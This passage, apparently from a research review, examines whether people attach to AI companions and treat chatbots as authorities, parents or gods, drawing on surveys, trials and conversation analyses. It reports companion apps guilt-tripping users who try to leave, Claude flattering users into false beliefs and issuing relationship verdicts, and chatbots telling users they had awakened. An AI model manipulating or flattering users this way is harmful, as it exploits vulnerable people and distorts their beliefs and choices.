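The team's main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. It rose over the month in every group, and faster in the friendly one. Enjoyment declined. In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The feeling that the AI understood them also declined, and faster with the friendly versions.

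Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people come to want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Talking to a friendly version instead of a cold one led to roughly one extra case for every 23 people. When people also discussed personal matters, which is closer to how they use real companions, the figure was roughly one for every 11. A month of friendly conversation did not make people less lonely, depressed or anxious.

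People were saddest to part with a moderately friendly version, and they liked the most effusive one less. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of friendliness with the strongest effect.

To avoid relying on questionnaires, the team also gave people the option of saying goodbye at the end, which took extra time. The 44% who did so reported much more sadness than those who skipped it. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions than to cold ones. Many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 16% of them felt worse afterwards.

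This is the best evidence that design can produce something like attachment, because random assignment rules out the possibility that lonely people picked the friendlier chatbot. But it doesn't establish that people were truly attached. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Attachment theory predicts this, but people also feel sad when a long television series ends. Falling enjoyment doesn't settle the question either, since children can be strongly attached to parents whose company they don't enjoy.

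### Comfort under threat

The main disagreement is over whether people turn to a chatbot for safety. Some of the evidence favors De Freitas. When Replika users in the closeness survey rated how much they could count on others "when things go wrong", they again placed Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. In a national survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves.

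De Freitas also cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant. It helped mainly because people felt heard, and it worked about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texts with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

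These results show that companions can comfort people, but a source of comfort isn't necessarily an attachment figure. The results are less informative about whom people seek out, because in the experiments the researchers told people what to do. Khan and Blagrove ask for evidence that a person in distress goes to this agent in particular. Following Bowlby, they count tiredness, illness and the absence of a loved one as distress, as well as danger, and they note that a distressed user at three in the morning is both tired and alone.

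That user is still hard to interpret, because at three in the morning there may be no one else to turn to. Bowlby's frightened four-year-olds stayed close to a stranger when the stranger was the only adult in the room. To learn whether people use a chatbot as a safe haven or just because it is available, researchers would have to see whether they still turn to it when a friend or partner is also available.

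A little evidence bears on this. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven American students who used ChatGPT and had romantic partners. One avoidant student would not usually go to a partner when emotions were highest, but said the AI was available at any time. Secure students treated the AI as an extra, and one called it a tool for getting thoughts in order. The study can't establish much, because the sample was small and the students chose their own attachment labels after a short briefing, but all of them at least had a partner to turn to besides the AI.

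A much larger survey, reported by Silicon Canals, asked a less useful question. It found that at least a third of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States showed one or more "attachment-related" behaviours toward chatbots, and 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. But the behaviours included polite language, which people also use with call centres. Telling secrets is a sign of intimacy, and research cited by Khan and Blagrove finds that adults often confide in people other than those they rely on for security. A person might tell a chatbot about an affair because its opinion of them doesn't matter to them.

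A better test could adapt the experiments on God. Researchers could show users the same hidden threat words and measure whether the name of their own companion then comes to mind faster than the name of another chatbot they use just as often. A positive result would be the kind of evidence that made the case for God as an attachment figure respectable, though the same doubts about priming would apply.

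### A base to explore from

De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest of the four. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. In the survey of teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. People who saw their companion as more humanlike reported that it improved their dealings with other people. These findings fit the idea that a companion gives people confidence, but a good self-help book could do the same, and few of the studies compared companions with other kinds of support.

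Other research raises the opposite worry, that companions replace human company or weaken social skills. De Freitas points out that the two strongest studies of this kind, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, lacked a comparison group without AI. He is right, but this limitation does not support the secure-base claim.

On the evidence so far, devoted Replika users have a lasting tie, probably to a particular character, that matters to them and hurts to lose. They say Replika comforts them. Researchers have mostly not tested whether users seek it for safety or whether its availability makes them bolder. De Freitas's claim that users show all four markers therefore goes too far, but so would denying that any such attachment exists, especially for people with few close friends.

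### A scale for anxiety and avoidance toward AI

Some psychologists have tried to measure attachment to AI directly. Yang and Oshio adapted the standard approach to human relationships in their Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. It measures attachment anxiety, meaning a need for reassurance and affection from AI, and attachment avoidance, meaning discomfort with emotional closeness to it. *Beyond Overlap*, a later study, used the scale and had participants rate seven statements from 1 to 7, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". Their answers were consistent across the statements, with a reliability of 0.82.

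Reliability doesn't show that the statements measure attachment. The two dimensions were developed to describe how people behave within a bond, so they work best when a bond already exists. An accountant who uses AI only for spreadsheets doesn't want its affection and would score low on anxiety, but it would be strange to call her securely attached to it. High avoidance is just as ambiguous, since people may keep their distance from a chatbot out of ordinary good sense or as a defence against closeness. The questionnaires about God had the same problem with people who had little interest in religion.

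Neuroscience News, in its report on the scale, cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI, only that ideas from human relationships may help to describe how people relate to it. Researchers also have not settled on what attachment to AI consists of. Khan and Blagrove found two questionnaires that are both called the AI Attachment Scale but divide attachment into entirely different components.

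### Looking after the chatbot

Many companion apps also encourage the reverse of attachment, in which the user looks after the AI. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. Some companions made the user feel guilty, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" One described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them from going. These tactics kept people talking longer.

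De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. By simulating distress, an app can activate the caregiving system, the set of motives that leads a parent to comfort a crying baby. Users who log off give up a source of comfort and also seem to abandon someone in need. On this account, people may neglect their friends because they are directing their care toward the AI, and not only because it satisfies their need for company. He predicts that guilt about leaving will explain some of this neglect even after researchers account for how much comfort people seek. This prediction is testable, but the audit showed only that the tactics exist and increase use.

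Other researchers have noticed similar designs. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes bots that appear to depend on a daily visit, which can make users feel obliged to tend to them constantly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a study of Replika forums that listed the bot's intense needs and demands among the things that might encourage emotional dependence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions that seem anxious about being abandoned, which puts the user in the position of a parent with a clingy child. Its account of how these traits affect people is speculative.

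The only loss that Replika users expected to mourn more than that of their AI companion was the loss of a pet, and people feed, walk and worry about their pets. People can also draw comfort from a dog, but they don't think it knows better than they do. We therefore can't tell from a high mourning score whether the user was in the position of the child or the parent.

Most companion relationships do not seem to be parental in either direction. In the two Replika surveys, 37% and 49% of users saw their companion as a partner, and in the broader sample of companion users, 55% saw theirs as a friend. De Freitas and colleagues describe a menu from which paying Replika subscribers can choose a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, but not a parent. Partners can be attachment figures too, but neither has to look up to the other.

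Roles can also mix within one conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married Reddit user who role-played a prince with "a female knight who was always protecting me". The user felt peace and comfort in that world, then emptiness after deleting the app. But the prince outranked his protector and played pranks on her. Users who address Claude as a parent or ask its permission are doing something different, and we cannot infer how common that is from evidence about AI companions.

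### Parent, God, chatbot and superintelligence

The table compares a small child's parent, God as many believers in the Abrahamic religions picture him, a present-day chatbot, and a hypothetical superintelligence.

| | Parent | God | Present chatbot | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Controls most of the child's world | Unlimited | Mostly words, plus any actions that people let it take | Possibly immense, depending on what it controls |
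| **Wisdom** | Knows far more than the child but makes mistakes | Complete | Knows more than the user about many subjects but may flatter | Far beyond the best humans in intellect, with no guarantee of good values |
| **Availability** | Usually near, sometimes busy or away | Constant, though he can seem absent | Almost constant while the service runs | Unknown |
| **Visible response** | Words, touch and action | None that an outsider can check | Immediate and personal, in words | Probably clear, perhaps not honest |
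| **Ability to abandon** | Can leave or die | Many trust that he won't, and some fear he will | Its company can change or withdraw it overnight | Its owners might withdraw it, or it might withdraw itself |

Part of the religious model carries over to chatbots. The research on God makes it plausible that people can seek comfort from something without a body, and chatbot users do report such comfort. Both believers and chatbot users can grieve when God or the chatbot seems to have gone. A chatbot's replies may make the bond easier to form, since the user doesn't have to imagine them. Some researchers think the replies change little. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way because the AI doesn't feel anything in return. But a person's expectations depend on how the other appears to respond, and in this respect a chatbot is much more like a parent than like God.

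The comparison with God fails most clearly on abandonment. A believer who feels deserted can go on trusting that God is there, as Mother Teresa did for decades, whereas a company can discontinue an AI companion. Replika users were reportedly unsure why their companions had changed or how long it would last, but they had a company to blame, and hundreds of posts mentioned refunds. Believers also usually grow up among people who teach them what God is like and how to approach him. Few adults today grew up with a chatbot, so findings about how parents pass on a bond with God have no real counterpart for AI yet.

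The idea that superintelligence would make the bond stronger is conjecture. Bowlby's attachment figure is someone who seems better able to cope, and a superintelligence would fit that description better than any parent. But De Freitas lists availability, apparent empathy and freedom from judgment among the features that draw people to AI companions, and does not list strength or wisdom. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones, but were sadder to part from the friendly ones. ChatGPT users feel less close to their capable assistant than Replika users do to their companions, although the two groups are different kinds of people with different reasons for using a chatbot.

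Warmth therefore seems to matter more than ability in people's attachment to present systems. If that remains true, people might readily obey a cold superintelligence but feel very little love for it, and they could still miss a much less capable companion more. A system that was both warm and vastly more capable than its users would be closer to the God of the believers in the earlier studies. People might feel safe with it, or might fear that something so powerful would leave them or refuse to help them.

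## How often do people treat AI as an authority, a parent or a god?

Devoted users of AI companions are a small and unusual group, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how people in general treat AI. Sharma and colleagues have better evidence, because they randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week of ordinary consumer use of Claude. A small model first filtered out conversations that had no bearing on the user's independence, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the remaining 110,233.

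### Saying that the AI knows best

Sharma and colleagues count authority projection only when the user says outright that the AI ranks above them. Repeatedly asking "what do you think?" or following every suggestion without question doesn't qualify. Neither does telling Claude "you are an expert lawyer", because people write this to get better answers.

Under the grading instructions, a case is mild if the user calls Claude the expert on one subject and moderate if they regularly rank its judgment above their own. One example of a severe case is a user who repeatedly tells Claude that it is like a parent to them and that they are lost without its guidance.

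Severe authority projection was the rarest of the four risk factors the team measured, appearing in one in 3,900 conversations, or about 380 in this sample. Attachment was about three times as common. The Decoder reports dependence on Claude in one in 2,500 conversations and vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in one in 300. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the same rate, about 26,000 of those would involve severe authority projection, though one devoted user could account for many of them.

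People can also treat someone as an authority without saying so. Most patients who follow their doctor's instructions never say that the doctor's judgment is better than their own. Deference to Claude therefore probably occurs in far more than one in 3,900 conversations. Sincere submission may be rarer than one in 3,900, because some of the users counted in that figure were playing.

### Mentors, masters, gods and parents

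The team sorted 539 conversations with authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. Mentors and expert advisers were the most common, with titles such as "Sensei" or "Maestro". Next came owners and masters, then divine figures, then parents and partners. The last group includes users who called Claude "husband", so parents alone made up a smaller share.

A mentor is a weak example of a parent, since many adults have mentors and argue with them. Many of the users who gave Claude a title like "boss" or "Guru" still corrected its mistakes and sometimes rejected its advice. The users who gave it divine titles are harder to interpret. One name they used was Nyarlathotep, a malevolent god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which suggests the title was playful. But some users in the same group deferred to Claude about marriage and careers.

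The second-largest group, after the mentors, consisted of grading errors by Claude Opus 4.5. In these conversations, users gave themselves the dominant role, for example by making Claude call them "Master". Under the grading instructions, these should have been scored as "none". When a behaviour is this rare, a few mistakes among a million ordinary conversations can make up a large share of the cases the grader flags.

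Role play adds to the problem. The instructions for grading false beliefs tell the model to ignore users who are knowingly role-playing, but the instructions for authority projection don't. Some of the users who called Claude "Master" were engaged in "pet-play", in which one person pretends to be the other's animal. A user who sets up such a game and can stop it at any time may be the one in charge.

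To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time, though coming within one is a lenient test when there are only four grades. The team also noticed that the machine-written summaries sometimes misdescribed the conversations. Privacy rules prevent outsiders from reading the originals, and the study covers only one company's product, so the order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

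### Harm and approval

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They also looked for signs that this had happened. Some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

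Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always come back to say so. Among conversations with disempowerment potential, such signs were more common when the user projected more authority onto Claude. Of the four risk factors, authority projection and attachment were the most strongly linked to these signs.

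This makes sense, because someone who thinks Claude always knows best has little reason to check what it tells them. The link is a reason to worry about authority projection, but it doesn't establish that authority projection causes harm. The same model graded both the projection and the harm from the same transcript, and a person in a crisis might be more likely both to defer and to act rashly.

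Users tend to like the risky conversations. The team examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on moral judgments that weren't theirs. It was above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

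Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The ratings could equally show that people enjoy being agreed with, since flattery was the most common way Claude encouraged false beliefs. The team didn't report ratings for authority projection itself, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. The team also used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train AI systems. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers this model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Ordinary training with preference models may therefore not make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to fix it.

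### Asking for a verdict

Users ask Claude for moral judgments far more often than they submit to its authority. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,883 conversations in which users left moral judgments to Claude to a moderate or severe degree, or about one conversation in 190. That count is nearly fifteen times the number of conversations they analysed for authority projection.

Users asked "am I wrong" or "who is right", and Claude often told them. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", said who deserved what, and in some disputes divided the blame by percentage. Some users ended relationships based on these verdicts. Users rarely argued with Claude, partly because the team selected conversations in which users handed over their judgment, and users who argue are less likely to meet that criterion.

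Asking AI for judgments is the everyday behaviour that most resembles treating it as a parent who judges. Users most often wanted a judgment on somebody else in their lives, then on their own conduct, and less often on their own worth. A user who wants Claude to agree that her ex-boyfriend is a manipulator is more like a child telling on her brother than a believer confessing her sins. But people also complain to friends this way, so her request doesn't show that she sees Claude as a parent.

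The team found no clear sign in this sample that users had taken on moral views that weren't their own. Such a change would be very hard to detect, because a person who has absorbed someone else's judgment usually thinks of it as theirs.

### Gods, prayers and spirals

Shipley (2026), who studies religion, asks in *The Guru in Your Pocket* whether AI could be the start of a new kind of religious movement. Shipley points out that people now ask chatbots why suffering occurs and what gives their lives meaning. Religions answer these questions, but people also put them to novelists, therapists and old friends, so asking a chatbot doesn't by itself show that someone treats it as a god.

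Explicitly religious talk about AI is easy to find online. For *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) collected 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums on topics such as futurism, AI and Christianity. They call treating AI as divine or semi-divine "GPTheology". Some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, and others treated ChatGPT as an infallible oracle. Some Christians feared that AI would produce the Antichrist, a belief that gives AI a supernatural role but involves none of the trust a child has in a parent.

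We can't tell from the study how common such beliefs are, because Cheres and colleagues searched for phrases like "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Their search terms for prayer and ritual also included "I ask AI for life advice" and "I talk to ChatGPT every day", which aren't religious. They liken carefully worded prompts to rituals, but people also reuse search queries because they worked before.

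Many of the posts were jokes. One user was always polite to AI so that it would spare him when the revolution came, and another looked forward to serving "AI overlords" in exchange for a life without work. These jokes are poor evidence that anyone wants AI to rule, though they may reflect some real awe or fear.

The idea of AI as a god is also older than ChatGPT. Cheres and colleagues cite the anthropologist Beth Singler, who wrote in 2020 about people who felt "blessed by the algorithm". In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church to worship AI, but it remained small and didn't last long. More recently, a Swiss church tried out an AI Jesus, and a Malaysian temple unveiled an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu. In both cases the AI speaks for a figure people already revered, so a worshipper could consult it without thinking AI itself is divine.

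Spiralism, named by the AI researcher Adele Lopez, is probably the closest thing to a religion that has grown out of chatbots. According to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), users believe they have made contact with a mystical force called the Spiral, which they connect with AI consciousness and AI rights, and they feel a duty to tell others about it. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across several social media sites. That is a tiny number compared with the billion or more people who use chatbots every month, although it leaves out anyone who kept their beliefs private. Many of the accounts also attracted little or no engagement, so the count doesn't mean that spiralism has a community of 10,000 people.

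Spiralists' shared imagery may come partly from the chatbots, which makes it harder to explain as projection. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how online groups interested in AI sentience converged on mirrors, portals, recursion and above all spirals. These images resemble the structure of a long conversation with a chatbot, in which each reply feeds into the next. Text about them can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat it to new users.

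Spiralists don't necessarily look up to AI as a child looks up to a parent, either. Brinsa describes chatbots telling users that the machine was trapped or had awakened, and that they shared a mission with it. In a related group of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who called themselves the AI's "Keeper" or "spiritual father" and believed they were helping it become conscious. Claude often confirmed this special role. These users had religious ideas about AI but saw themselves as its parent.

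Ordinary use can also lead people to treat AI as divine or as a romantic partner. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who began by asking a chatbot for career advice. The conversations drifted toward spirituality and romance, with repeated references to "divinity" and "goddess", and the user eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Such cases can be very serious for the people involved, but they come from research on delusions, so they aren't evidence about the average user.

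### Comfort without faith

Many more people use chatbots for comfort than worship them. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). About half used chatbots, and one in ten adults, or about one user in five, used them for emotional support. A smaller share used them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that young adults were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support.

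Few of these people seem to regard AI as a benevolent protector. Four in ten adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, even though they were the most likely to turn to chatbots for support. Most adults also had little confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively or that companies would develop it responsibly, but this doesn't imply that they would prefer to have AI in charge.

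A second Pew survey, in June 2026, asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 39% of adults said hurt and 19% said help. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30 said hurt. Some people apparently seek comfort from chatbots even though they think doing so is bad for others, and perhaps for themselves.

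### Chatbots as oracles

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask AI to do, not whether they call it an authority. It counts a request as oracular if the user wants AI to settle a subjective personal question rather than help them work out an answer. The table gives an example of both kinds of request for each of the paper's four tasks.

| Task | Oracular request | Request for help |
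|---|---|---|
| **Understanding oneself or others** | Is my sister angry with me? | What might her message mean? |
| **Judging right and wrong** | Was I selfish to say no? | How might each of us see this? |
| **Choosing what to do** | Should I move to Leeds? | What are my options? |
| **Expressing oneself** | Write my apology to her. | Make my apology shorter. |

A language model sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 72% and 74% of the time. More than 90% of requests to understand someone or judge right and wrong were oracular, compared with about 45% of requests for help choosing what to do. People therefore often ask AI for a list of options before they act, but rarely ask it for several interpretations of something like a text message.

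Cheng and colleagues also ran the same analysis on ChatGPT or Claude histories submitted by 52 Americans, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question would be oracular rose by about 40% a year. The number of oracular requests more than doubled each year, but people were also sending about twice as many messages overall, so oracular requests did not clearly grow as a share of the total.

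The participants didn't realise how often they made oracular requests. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. When an oracular kind was among a person's three most common, 49% of the time they left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for the other kinds. The wording may have contributed, because the researchers described the two styles as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second is more flattering. Still, when shown the results, nearly all participants accepted them as accurate. Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracular requests, and only six leaned toward wanting AI to tell them what to do.

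One participant reported asking AI to make decisions when under stress and working things out alone again once life had calmed down. We would expect this if people turn to AI as they turn to an attachment figure, but we would also expect it of anyone who is tired and busy.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether people's picture of AI affects what they ask of it. They had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human, though both were language models. People made oracular requests in 20% of their messages to the "AI" and 11% of their messages to the "human". But the researchers had told the "human" model to imitate a person, so it behaved differently, and the label may not explain the whole gap.

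Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those whose earlier descriptions of AI were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of making an oracular request. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people consult AI in this way because they see it as both warm and competent. Young children see good parents in much the same way, but patients see a well-liked doctor similarly, and the study didn't ask participants about their parents. Consulting AI about personal matters may also lead people to see it as warm.

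Flattery seems to have little effect on how often people treat a chatbot as an oracle. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, oracular requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to one that contradicted its users and 4.4% to a balanced one. The two biased chatbots may have received more of these requests because they took sides, and people ask for more verdicts from a chatbot that readily gives them. The differences were small and didn't grow over the three weeks.

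People also slightly prefer answers that give a verdict. When 198 people compared pairs of answers, they chose the one that gave a verdict 54% of the time. This preference disappeared when the researchers asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation.

### Comparing the rates

The more recent of the two public collections contains 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. Of these prompts, 38% were personal questions of the kinds in the table, and at least 45% of each kind were oracular, so oracular questions made up at least one prompt in six. The rate was much lower in the older collection, from 2023 and 2024. Its 1.8 million English conversations yielded about 11,000 personal questions, which works out to at least one oracular request for every 400 conversations or so.

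These figures measure different things in different groups of people, so the gap between them isn't surprising. Even the lower one is about ten times the rate of severe authority projection on Claude. People commonly ask AI to settle personal matters but very rarely tell it "I submit."

The common habit is also much milder. Asking a chatbot to plan one's evening counts as oracular, and Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether people followed the answers. They do point out that people have long used oracles and coin tosses to find out what they already wanted. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to leave her job, feel disappointed when it says yes, and realise that she wants to stay. She has asked for a decision without deferring to the chatbot.

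## Do attachment style and religious belief predict trust in AI?

Studies of whether attachment style or religious belief predicts trust in AI have found mostly weak or contradictory results. If people treat AI as they once treated their parents, then what they learned to expect from their parents should affect how they treat AI. How a parent behaved has no obvious bearing on how well a chatbot works, so a link between attachment style and trust in AI would suggest that people bring old expectations to it. A link between religion and trust in AI might mean something similar for people who are used to asking God for guidance.

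### What the two hypotheses predict

The correspondence and compensation hypotheses are about God but are easy to extend to AI. On the correspondence hypothesis, people expect from AI what they have learned to expect from other people. Secure people should trust it fairly easily. People high in avoidance should keep away from it and doubt that it will help them. People high in anxiety may want its help but should doubt that they can rely on it. On the compensation hypothesis, people look to AI for what others have failed to give them, so insecure or distressed people should turn to it more than secure people do.

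These predictions are mostly compatible, because correspondence is about what a person expects and compensation is about where a person goes for help. A man may think poorly of a chatbot's advice and still talk to it every night because he has nobody else. Anxious people could therefore trust AI less and also use it more for comfort. But if psychologists accepted every combination of results as support for the theory, they would repeat a mistake from the research on attachment to God.

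Avoidance is a sharper test of the two hypotheses. If correspondence is right, avoidant people should keep away from AI, but if compensation is right, they might welcome help that doesn't require intimacy.

### Security and trust

The best evidence for correspondence comes from *Attachment and trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillath, Ai and colleagues, 2021). In the first study, people higher in attachment anxiety trusted AI less. In the second, making some people feel more anxious about relationships lowered their trust in AI, and making others feel more secure raised it. In the third, reminders of security raised trust compared with neutral reminders, but reminders that merely put people in a good mood did not.

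The good-mood comparison matters because cheerful people might trust anything more. These experiments are better evidence of cause than a survey, though they share the general weaknesses of priming research. UCLA's *Are You Mistrustful Of AI?* describes the participants as 178 women and 70 men, mostly white, with a median age of 21.5. Gillath and colleagues told them that AI included helpers like Siri and Alexa, medical diagnostic aids and self-driving vehicles.

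People can trust a self-driving car without treating it as a parent. Attachment theory also offers another explanation of these results, which is that reminders of a loving relationship may make people bolder in general, as reminders of God seem to. In that case, the attachment figure in these experiments was a human being, and AI was just something new that people felt bold enough to try. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same reminders also make people trust a new vaccine or an unfamiliar airline.

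### Anxiety and comfort

A 2025 survey suggests the opposite. For *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy surveyed 239 American adults who had never used AI for counselling. Because of Gillath's results, they predicted that insecurely attached people would be less willing to try it. Participants filled in an attachment questionnaire, read a neutral article about AI counselling, and said how much they trusted it and how likely they were to use it if they needed support. People higher in attachment anxiety were slightly more willing to use it (odds ratio 1.39, where 1 would mean no link; p = .04).

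This result is fragile. The plain correlation between anxiety and willingness was .06, and the link appeared only in a model that adjusted for age, gender and avoidance. Anxiety and avoidance correlated at .67, which makes their effects hard to separate in a sample of this size. Adding attachment barely improved the model, while adding trust to a similar model improved it about forty times as much. In the result's favour, the link was stronger among the 116 people who were completely unfamiliar with AI counselling (odds ratio 1.74).

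Wu and colleagues suggest that AI counselling appeals to anxious people because it is always available, doesn't judge them and can keep reassuring them. If so, we might expect anxious people who use AI to have trouble stopping. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang of 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. Those higher in attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back. They also reported stronger emotional bonds with AI, which accounted for part of the link between attachment anxiety and problematic use.

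The link also depended on how people saw AI. Anxiety strongly predicted problematic use among those who tended to see it as humanlike, but not significantly among those who didn't. Compensation would explain this, since it is hard to use something as a substitute for a caregiver without seeing it as some sort of person. But anxious people are also more prone to problems with smartphones and online games, so the link may partly reflect a general difficulty with stopping. And because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't rule out that heavy use of AI makes people more worried about their relationships.

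Anxious people often seek reassurance from partners whose reliability they doubt, so they might also distrust AI in general but go to it for comfort anyway. That would reconcile these findings, but the counselling survey supports it only weakly. Trust in AI counselling and willingness to try it correlated at .77, so people who distrusted it seldom wanted to try it. Anxiety had almost no correlation with trust (−.02), whereas Gillath's results would lead us to expect a clearly negative one.

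The kind of AI may matter as much as the difference between trust and comfort. Wu and colleagues point out that counselling calls for empathy in a way that driving doesn't, and that their survey probably didn't activate people's attachment systems. I think this second point is a serious problem for most surveys on the subject, because someone calmly filling in a questionnaire isn't looking for comfort. A better study would upset a randomly chosen group of participants, then measure how much they trust AI and whether they turn to it or to a friend.

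Avoidance has predicted very little, although it should have helped to separate the hypotheses. According to Wu and colleagues, Gillath's team found no significant link between avoidance and trust in AI. Wu and colleagues' own survey found no significant link between avoidance and either trust or willingness, though avoidant people leaned slightly against trying AI counselling.

In research on God, by contrast, avoidance was one of the more reliable predictors. If people approached AI as believers approach God, avoidance should matter here too. One reason it may not is that prayer usually involves relying on someone, which avoidant people dislike, whereas people can think of a chatbot as a tool.

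### Reminders of God

Religious belief could raise or lower trust in AI. A believer is used to relying on a being wiser than any human and might extend the habit to AI. But a believer who already feels safe with God has less need of another protector.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. After thinking about God, participants relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider recommendations from AI, on matters ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. The paper also reports that data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors (automated financial advisers) fit the same pattern.

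They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so makes human advisers less appealing. This explanation does not involve seeing AI as a god. They also tested whether AI appeals to people because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for this. In a 2023 Duke University press release, *Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI*, Cutright proposed that "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" might make consumers more open to AI's recommendations.

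The effect then failed to replicate. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five original experiments that were run online and found no statistically significant effect of thinking about God on reliance on AI. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the repeated experiments. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that being reminded of God explained only about a tenth of one percent of the variation in people's responses.

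In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on whether participants properly do the task meant to remind them of God, and on what they already think of AI. This is possible, since a writing task can't affect someone who skips it, and many people's opinions of AI changed after ChatGPT appeared. However, researchers can often find some condition under which an effect that failed to replicate still seems to hold. Excluding people who did the task badly can also create differences between randomly assigned groups.

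The reply is therefore a good reason to run a new experiment that sets these conditions in advance. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the five had failed, so they haven't ruled out every version of the claim. But until a new test finds the effect, we shouldn't assume that thinking about God makes people trust AI.

### Are religious people more open to AI?

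Years of religious practice might affect how people use AI even if a brief reminder of God does not. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in March and September 2025. People who called themselves more religious said they sought moral advice from AI chatbots more often, with correlations of .21 and .27. The correlations were higher, at .31 and .33, when the researchers measured religion by how often people prayed and attended services. The link remained after they adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

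Religious people seem to ask AI for moral advice more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often from all sorts of sources. Zheng and colleagues measured this general habit by asking about 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In a statistical model that included this habit, people's open-mindedness on moral issues and their view of AI as a moral authority, religious practice had almost no remaining link to asking AI for advice in the first study and only a small one in the second.

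The second study also measured deference to authority and the tendency to see AI as humanlike. Neither explained anything further once the team controlled for the other variables. This counts against the idea that believers consult AI mainly because religion has taught them to obey.

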